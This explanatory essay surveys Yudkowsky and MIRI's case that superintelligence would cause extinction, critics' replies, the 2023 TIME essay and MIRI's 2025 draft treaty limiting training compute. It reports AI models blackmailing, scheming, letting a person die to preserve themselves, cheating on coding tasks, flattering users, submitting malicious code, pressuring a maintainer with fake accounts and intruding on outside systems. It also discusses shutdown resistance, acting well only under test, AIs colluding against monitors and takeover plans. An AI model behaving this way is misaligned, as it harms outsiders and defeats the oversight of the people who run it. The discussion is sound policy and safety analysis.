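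In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think fit their theory. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming, and several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario constructed by Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and some chatbots reinforced their users' delusions.

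Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, which counts against the idea that AIs have alien motives. Collier makes a similar point about flattery, which keeps users engaged and makes money for the company. She adds that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, and that open hostility from it was extremely rare.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay pointed out that even a human who became superintelligent might cause a disaster simply by being selfish, so motives do not have to be alien to be dangerous. The listed cases are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably train AIs to be nice, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

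Yudkowsky and Soares also think a chatbot's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its goals, since companies train chatbots to be friendly and models with many different goals would learn to act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies might also be plotting to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody spent months adjusting the colleague's brain until the colleague produced cookies. But Barnett and colleagues are right that this defence limits the evidence for the theory. If the theory predicts that weak AIs will act friendly whatever their goals, then years of friendly behaviour neither refute nor support it. Its support has to come from elsewhere, mostly from the argument about training and the example of evolution.

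### Why a harmless goal could lead to conflict

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a robot that wanted to fetch tea would fetch less coffee. Money, energy and computers would help it secure its coffee supply. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. This is why Yudkowsky thinks he can predict that a misaligned superintelligence would seek power, even though he does not know what it would want the power for.

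MIRI tried to design an agent that would let people shut it down, and failed. An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it values finishing its task more than being off, and a reason to get itself switched off if it values being off more. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown to training a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn this exception, but he expects it to fail when the system is given very different problems.

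According to MIRI, people would die because they were in a superintelligence's way. It could use the air, water, food and sunlight they depend on for something else, and they could build a rival superintelligence. If the first superintelligence's machines multiplied fast enough, their waste heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz says critics often miss that none of this requires malice.

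Some people hope that a superintelligence would keep humans alive to trade with them. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking the other's resources, just as people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars.

MacAskill objects to arguing from the claim that most possible goals would be fatal. He says that most directions in which someone could point a gun would miss the target, but that this tells you little about whether someone who is aiming will hit it. Harms accepts this but replies that developers aim poorly. The number of bad goals is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the dispute is about how well training can select a good one.

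MacAskill also suggests that an AI might want resources but, like many people, value each additional amount less. It might then prefer a guaranteed salary to a gamble on taking over the world. This could work with an AI that thinks it might lose, but one that is sure of winning would not see a takeover as a gamble. Even an unsure AI might think it risky to leave humans in charge, since they could replace it.

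### Whether it would win

MIRI says we should think of a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people, which amounts to nearly 200 years of thinking every week. In Yudkowsky's usual example, the AI builds the protein-based machinery he described in 2013, which spreads around the world and then kills everyone at the same moment.

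Kraus doubts that intelligence leads so easily to power, since companies could make their models harder to steal, laboratories could tighten security, and cheaper AIs could watch more capable ones for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Collier, commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms's response to her review, reports that the biologists she asked were all extremely sceptical that anyone could develop such machines without many slow experiments.

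According to Mowshowitz, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that these stories depend on a series of unlikely events. Mowshowitz answers that an AI could prepare many plans and would need only one to work. For example, a plan that requires five lucky events, each with a 50 percent chance, succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If 20 such plans are tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 47 percent.

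The AI's plans would not be independent in practice, because a failed attempt would warn people, who might then shut it down before it could try again. The number of attempts it gets depends on how well it can hide them and how quickly people respond, and neither side can calculate that number. But Yudkowsky's case against building superintelligence does not require certainty that it would win. Mowshowitz points out that a large chance would be reason enough.

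### The first critical try

Engineers usually make things safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and building them again. Yudkowsky thinks this will fail with superintelligence because of what he calls the "first critical try". Developers can test their methods only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from correcting them, but the methods must work on the first AI that can do both.

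Those tests may be misleading. An AI with no real chance of taking over has little reason to try, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a better chance. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to trust people with great power by watching them play a board game. Some problems may also appear only at higher levels of ability. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that deliberately deceives its developers. If deception appears about midway among these problems, about half of the others will appear only after developers can no longer take the AI's behaviour at face value.

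Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to go through a similar stage, strong enough to cause trouble but not to take over, and developers to use that stage to find and fix problems. They say developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way.

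Collier also argues that gradual progress would give people more than one shot. In the main text of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect. Earlier space missions would help but would not provide a second chance. Similarly, people would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with one that could succeed.

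Collier rightly replied that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on who is defending the world and what AIs they have. A system that could have won against the world of 2025 might lose to a later world with better security and many other capable AIs. Harms is still right that some system may eventually be the first that could win.

### Why a fast takeoff makes this worse

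The speed of takeoff determines how much the first dangerous system differs from the last one that developers could safely test. Suppose they need six months to find a new kind of failure, understand it and fix it. If AI takes four years to go from human level to being able to defeat humanity, they can do this eight times, each time on a system not much weaker than the next. If it takes three months, they cannot do it even once. Yudkowsky also expects that a sharp gain in ability would break many safeguards at once, so developers would have several new problems to fix.

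MacAskill's estimate falls between these cases. His best guess, in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year. At that rate, the four years in the example would shrink to about one, leaving time for about two rounds of fixes. He gives a much larger explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance.

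Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. Harms agrees, and says the AI in the Sable story cannot improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. Collier still finds the story abrupt, because Sable's developers set it to think for sixteen hours overnight and by the end it has a workable plan to escape. Other commenters replied that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but were less able to act on them.

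The argument that there is a first critical try, and that failing it would be fatal, still holds if takeoff is slow. It is much harder to show that people would almost certainly fail. If each system closely resembles the one before, methods that worked on the last ten are more likely to work on the next. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent, far below MIRI's figure for extinction. Harms says current alignment work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, and MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure of that.

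The answer depends partly on whether AI can help with alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. Researchers can test some ideas on weaker models, but the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

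Kraus also criticises the story for leaving the rest of the world much as it was in 2025. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, still unsolved when the book came out, yet its developers do no real safety testing. Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus expects job losses, scams and other visible harms to make people more alert long before then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity is not good at responding to shocks.

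### Attacks on real targets in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

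This is good evidence that a capable model can harm outsiders in pursuit of a task, at least when its usual safeguards are off. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Yudkowsky's argument, because a model could behave this way simply by pursuing its task too hard, without a lasting goal of its own or any interest in survival or power.

If later models did better in the same test, Barnett and colleagues could take this as a sign that developers find and fix problems. Yudkowsky worries that the models might instead have become better at noticing tests and behaving well during them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how the models behave when they do not suspect a test.

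In 2026, agents from OpenAI also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion is evidence that AI agents can cause trouble for outsiders who never agreed to take part in an experiment. But people discovered it and could respond, so we can learn little from it about an AI that could prevent them from responding.

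## 2023: the call to shut down large training runs everywhere

If the first AI that can defeat humanity must already be aligned, people can either learn to align it in time or not build it. Yudkowsky spent about twenty years working on alignment. Until 2023, MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution than in a worldwide agreement, which it thought was obviously difficult. By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost most of his hope in a technical solution and had no alternative plan. In 2023 he asked governments to close every large AI computing centre in the world.

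### "Death with dignity"

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong saying that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He suggested that people working on AI risk stop expecting to survive and try instead to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Only the title, which presented this as MIRI's new strategy, and the closing answer were jokes.

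Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each "bit" of dignity doubles them. If the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, one bit raises it to about 0.2 percent, and ten bits would raise it to about 51 percent. By this measure, a small contribution counts even when the outlook is terrible. He agreed that enough bits would save everyone, but he didn't expect people to find them.

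He also described how a success in interpretability research might go unused. Researchers might notice signs that a model was planning to deceive its operators, but when their managers asked what to do about it, nobody would know. The project would continue because the signs were uncertain and competitors were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

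That is already a reason to stop every laboratory at once, but he did not ask governments to do it. He wrote that the problem was not mainly the political one of getting people to listen. He also told readers not to abandon their ethics for desperate schemes to save the world, because these would fail and do harm.

Many readers disliked the slogan "dying with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish was willing to assume that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise its log odds of survival, but he found the slogan depressing and doubted that it would help him maximise those odds. The "outs" in the title are cards that could still rescue a losing hand.

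### A larger audience

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The models were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected, and those people now found it more plausible that someone could build a lethal AGI with few or no new algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one forecast of 52 years.

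The same products made the public and politicians much more willing to listen. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a bleak interview to the podcast Bankless, and one of the hosts warned listeners to skip it if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. Friends told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He thought this was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

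### The open letter and the reply in TIME

In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

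Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that the pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that they were asking for too little. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control as AI became "human-competitive", whereas he worried about what would happen after AI became smarter than people. He thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing.

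Yudkowsky argued from a rough comparison that a six-month pause was too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could easily take half as long. Alignment research could also take as long as AI research did, or longer. But even if thirty years is ten times too long, the work would still take three years, which is six times the proposed pause.

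The organisers did not think six months would be enough either. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter*, the Future of Life Institute (2023) said the regulation it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer", and hoped a pause would help build the political will for it. The disagreement was partly about tactics. A modest request can attract signatures that an extreme one would lose, and a first success can lead to others. Yudkowsky thought people who had just heard about the danger deserved to know how much was needed to avoid it. He also thought politicians would agree to such large measures only if they believed their own children would otherwise die.

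### What the essay asks governments to do

Yudkowsky's main demand was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. A ban in one country would send the work elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute could argue that its six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, but that argument doesn't apply to an indefinite pause. If the nearest rival is a year behind, a country that stops alone delays the dangerous system by about a year.

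Individual researchers face the same problem. Yudkowsky wrote that many of them expected a catastrophe and kept working because others would carry on without them. An agreement that binds everyone removes that excuse. It also reduces the competitive pressure on companies, which is why the Future of Life Institute suspected that the laboratories themselves would welcome a pause.

Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. He thought a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would be just as deadly if a military had built it. He also thought an exemption would undermine the diplomacy, because China had to see that the United States was trying to prevent a disaster rather than gain an advantage. The one exception that tempted him was for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it could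 talk or plan. He would have dropped that exception if it complicated the agreement.

Governments would also shut down all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. This goes much further than the open letter. Companies use the same kind of cluster to run finished models for customers, so closing them would take away services that people already use. But inspectors would not have to work out what each cluster was doing, which is an advantage because a large cluster left open for permitted work can switch to a forbidden training run.

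Governments would also cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI, at a level below the banned runs, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After five years, a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To keep ability from rising, governments would have to halve the cap every year, to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after five years and 10²² after ten. One H100 can perform 10²² FLOP in under four months.

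A ceiling that falls this fast eventually covers equipment that no government can realistically monitor, which is why Yudkowsky doubted in 2006 that limits on hardware would help. Large training runs are much easier to control, but controlling them helps only while powerful AI requires them. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if nobody could test them at scale, but unless they stopped improving altogether, the ceiling would delay powerful AI only for a limited time.

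In the essay, Yudkowsky also asked governments to track every GPU sold, since they cannot enforce a ceiling without knowing who has the chips. The open letter's signatories similarly wanted regulators to track large pools of computing power. Yudkowsky did not say how high the ceiling should be or how large a cluster or training run must be to count as large.

### The airstrike passage

The most notorious part of the essay concerns countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence reports indicate such a country is building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

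In the next paragraph he asked governments to state openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also said nuclear-armed allies should be willing to accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. He did not propose using nuclear weapons or ask private citizens to attack anything.

Much of the coverage was less careful. Futurism reported that he wanted to end AI "militantly" and "by any means necessary", neither of which is his wording. Mike Solana, in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, treated the essay as a suggestion to start bombing. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was the harshest. It said Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that would not stop their research.

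That last claim is false, but the headline is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky considers preventing extinction more important than preventing nuclear war, and he accepts a higher risk of nuclear war. Someone who thinks advanced AI is far off or would probably be harmless can reasonably describe this as preferring nuclear war to AI research.

### Whether it was a call for violence

Yudkowsky answered in notes dated 30 and 31 March, included in a forum copy of the TIME essay. He argued that every law ultimately depends on force, because people who defy it go to jail and police may shoot those who try to escape. He said an effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had spelled out these harms, he said, so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty wasn't worth them.

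He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks many restrictions on building homes are wrong and knows that the state would ultimately enforce them with guns, but does not want anyone to shoot the city councillor responsible. He warned that describing his proposal as a call for violence might encourage terrorism. His reply to the narrower charge that he was inviting private attacks is convincing, because the essay is about what states should do, and a year earlier he had told his readers not to throw away their ethics in desperation.

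The airstrike is harder to describe as ordinary law enforcement. Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only the countries that join them, so a state that never signed the treaty would not be breaking it. He calls a threat against a non-signatory "extraordinary". He cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and he thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that attack, so it shows that states sometimes carry out such strikes, but not that other states consider them lawful.

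Osirak is also an easy case militarily, because Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither could Syria, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Neither attack led to a full-scale war. Yudkowsky says the allies should destroy the data centre even if its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, so the nuclear risk he accepts is retaliation by the other side.

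He had two reasons for announcing all this in advance. If Russia, for example, believed the allies would back down when they had actually decided to strike, the two sides could end up in a war that neither wanted. He blamed both world wars on this kind of confusion. That is a great simplification, but a clear warning does give a government a reason not to build in the first place. His second reason was that the threat would let the plan work without every country's consent. He wrote that if all of them had to join voluntarily, the plan would not be viable even in imagination.

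Beyond its headline, Vice made the stronger objection that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other's territory, a war would certainly follow, and it might kill billions of people to prevent something that might never happen. Yudkowsky's example avoids part of this problem because it puts the United States and China on the same side and makes Russia the holdout. His plan therefore depends on Washington and Beijing agreeing first. If either refused, the threat of a strike would be far more dangerous to carry out and much harder to believe.

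The rest of the objection depends on the odds. Suppose a nuclear war would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people. Counting only deaths among those eight billion, a strike that adds 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 6.25 points. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently powerful AI would almost certainly kill everyone, so on his estimate the strike easily meets that condition. Someone who puts the danger from that data centre at 1 percent should refuse any strike that adds more than 1.6 points to the risk of nuclear war.

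Even someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears has to ask how much of the danger an airstrike on a data centre would remove. A country that loses one data centre may build the next one underground, in which case the strike would only have delayed the danger and perhaps started a war. In favour of the strike, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while extinction would also prevent all future generations. People who disagree about the airstrike therefore mostly disagree about how dangerous the training run is.

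### What came of the two proposals

A reporter raised the essay at the White House press briefing on 30 March, within a day of its publication. The reporter quoted its line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), records laughter. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had a "comprehensive process" in place and pointed to a blueprint for AI rights it had published the previous October.

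The laboratories did not pause. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. Six months later the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), though the letter had made it more respectable to voice deep fears about AI. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, found that companies and consumers had only taken up AI faster. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures.

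The Future of Life Institute later moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He called it a last resort that he had spent twenty years trying to avoid, and wrote that he expected everyone to die. MIRI was slightly more hopeful. His essay had been TIME's most visited page for a week, though that did not mean readers agreed with it. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were also among the signers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened an AI forum by asking guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

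During 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work and gave alignment research lower priority. It thought policy was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of. Its researchers' forecasts help explain the choice. If AGI is about nine years away and alignment may take thirty, more alignment research is of little use unless someone also delays AGI. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it wanted governments to hold back frontier development "for a very long time".

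Lisa Thiergart at MIRI disagreed. She accepted that a policy push could help in the short term, but thought the institute was better at research than advocacy. She wanted more technical work, with experiments where possible, that could support safety standards and persuade government scientists and the people who run AI laboratories. She expected more from these people over the next one to three years than from major regulation. Her criticism has some force, because MIRI had little political experience and its charitable status limits how much it can lobby.

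By May 2024, MIRI's new goal was as blunt as Yudkowsky's TIME essay. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated it as "Shut it Down" and explained that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI built up a communications team to make that case to the public. It also set up a technical governance team to study the practical questions about a halt that Yudkowsky's essay had left open.

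## 2025: a draft treaty and how it would be enforced

In November 2025, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes answers to questions Yudkowsky's TIME essay had left open, such as who would inspect the data centres and what governments should try before an airstrike. It starts from the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but Yudkowsky is not a co-author, and the numbers and procedures come from the four team members.

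The book's website has an earlier version without a byline, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It warns that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well. The two texts share most of their wording, including the limits on training and the rules on force. They differ mainly in who would be in charge.

In the essay, Yudkowsky wanted governments to close every large GPU cluster, but both drafts would let data centres stay open under supervision. People could keep using the AI models they already had, even models far above the limit for new ones.

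Scher and colleagues concede that governments lacked the political will to adopt such an agreement in 2025. They wanted a text ready in case leaders changed their minds. They suggest that the halt could end after alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems in their field.

### Who would be in charge

In the team's draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries can join. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which can act only if all members agree. A technical body under the council coordinates the inspections and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency its director can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

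The website draft sets up a new International Superintelligence Agency instead. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. The council decides most questions by majority vote.

The team's version is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, since neither has to obey a majority of other countries. But it gives each a veto over inspections. If American intelligence agencies suspected a secret project in China, a short-notice inspection would need China's consent. The council in the website draft could order that inspection over China's objection.

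Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. The technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. A refusal to allow an inspection would also be a warning, though the other side would still not know what was inside the building.

### The limits on training

Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, though the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

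The draft treaty sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had released many of these for anyone to download, and no government can recall all the copies. The stricter limit is meant to stop people from making such models much more capable.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model. The limit would therefore keep new models well below the 2025 frontier, unless their developers had much better methods.

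MIRI would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody knows what those are until after training, when it may be too late. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and inspectors can check it. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, because better data or algorithms can produce a better model with less of it.

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. MIRI admits that its limit is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build one with the methods available when the agreement starts. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This is a good argument for a low limit, but not a reason to choose 10²⁴ over 10²³.

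### Why the number of chips needs a limit too

The agreement also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. If a training run uses 40 percent of each chip's roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the 16 chips together perform

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second.

They reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 percent efficiency, which shortens the times to 7.3 days and two years. The table uses the longer times.

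| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The training limit would be hard to enforce alone, because the owner of 1,000 unregistered chips could break it in a month. The cluster limit would make any unregistered cluster too slow to break the training limit in a reasonable time, and would let inspectors see what the faster clusters are doing. It would achieve little by itself, though, because inspectors would know where the chips were but have no rule to enforce there.

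Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. MIRI says that even with a limit of 16, inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of that size.

Many small clusters could also work together over the internet. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if communication between them caused no delay. The agreement forbids this, but the owner of any one cluster could claim to be using it for something harmless. In April 2026 MIRI tightened the definition to count the chips' memory as well as their speed. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a secret network able to train a frontier-scale model would now need several times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and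 any of them could report the project.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Members would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

Scher and colleagues think governments could find the largest sites within days or weeks. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. The team expects sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Governments would look for the harder-to-find sites using sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews and sting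 operations. Under the team's timetable, the smallest covered clusters would be registered only in the second year, long after the 120-day deadline.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the council would have to approve every sale of chip-making equipment. This is because a country that left the agreement could use the equipment to make chips for years.

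China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign the treaty as one. The team suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Inspectors at registered sites would have to distinguish training from running finished models. Training usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so slow connections between chips can hinder training while still letting people use a chatbot. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. If inspectors still could not tell the difference, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The team estimates that chips able to report their own use securely and remotely would take two to five years to develop.

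The system is designed to detect training. In August 2025 the team did not think existing models were clearly capable enough that using them would do much to advance superintelligence. Once models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors also have to know what people use them for. That is much more intrusive, and the training limit does not help, because it leaves existing models in use.

### The restrictions on research

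Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on compute by about a factor of three a year. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

The agreement therefore restricts work on better training methods for general AI, on training across scattered computers, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would supervise some of this research and ban the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. The website draft goes further by restricting all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

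Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

The task is harder than these numbers make it look. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The team recognises that a few people looking for a new approach on ordinary computers would leave little for inspectors to find.

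The team's precedents are mixed. US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. But the United States restricted the export of cryptography as a military technology until 1996, and strong cryptography spread abroad anyway. Better algorithms would be just as easy to copy. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work, is a more promising model because it gave them a reason to stay out of weapons programmes.

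Research on particular uses is also hard to separate from research on general AI. A better way to train a medical model may work for any other model too. The technical body would have to decide case by case, and every mistake would either delay useful research or allow research the agreement is meant to stop.

The restrictions could also slow alignment research, since researchers couldn't study stronger models or get help from them. The team allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but considers relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble. A halt would help a great deal if alignment research mainly needs time, but much of that time would be wasted if the research needs experiments on more capable models.

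### Could a member cheat?

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A government could hide some of these before the agreement began. With 1,000 of them in an ordinary warehouse, it could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in 29 days, and the team is not sure that anyone would find a site that small.

Those 1,000 chips could break the limit, but a frontier-scale run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about eight years. Ten thousand chips could do it in under ten months, but they would need at least seven megawatts of power and be much easier to find. A site small enough to escape notice could therefore not come close to the largest training runs, which gives the agreement a margin of safety. That margin would shrink if secret research continued, because better algorithms would let the same site train a more capable model.

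Insiders might also report the project. The agreement protects whistleblowers from retaliation, cancels any contract that would stop them from reporting a violation, and offers asylum to them and their families. People who believed a superintelligence could kill their children would have a strong reason to speak up. A government could try to recruit only people who did not believe this, but it would struggle to staff a project with thousands of workers that way.

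If the council approved an inspection, the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The country could not remove a large data centre in that time, and other members could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But it could stop an illegal training run and send the model elsewhere over the internet. The inspectors would then find unregistered chips, which is a violation in itself, but they might not find the model.

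### What arms control shows

The team compares almost every article to an existing treaty. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said the precedents show only that countries have done similar things before, not that it would be easy.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most members gave up the right to nuclear weapons. They can have civilian nuclear technology if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect it. The AI agreement similarly lets countries use AI chips if they accept monitoring. The nuclear agency monitors more than 700 sites, with over 1,400 cameras, so inspection on this scale is possible.

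India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. People still generally regard the treaty as a success, since many more countries might have built them without it. But if Yudkowsky is right that a single superintelligence would kill everyone, one such exception would be enough for an AI agreement to fail.

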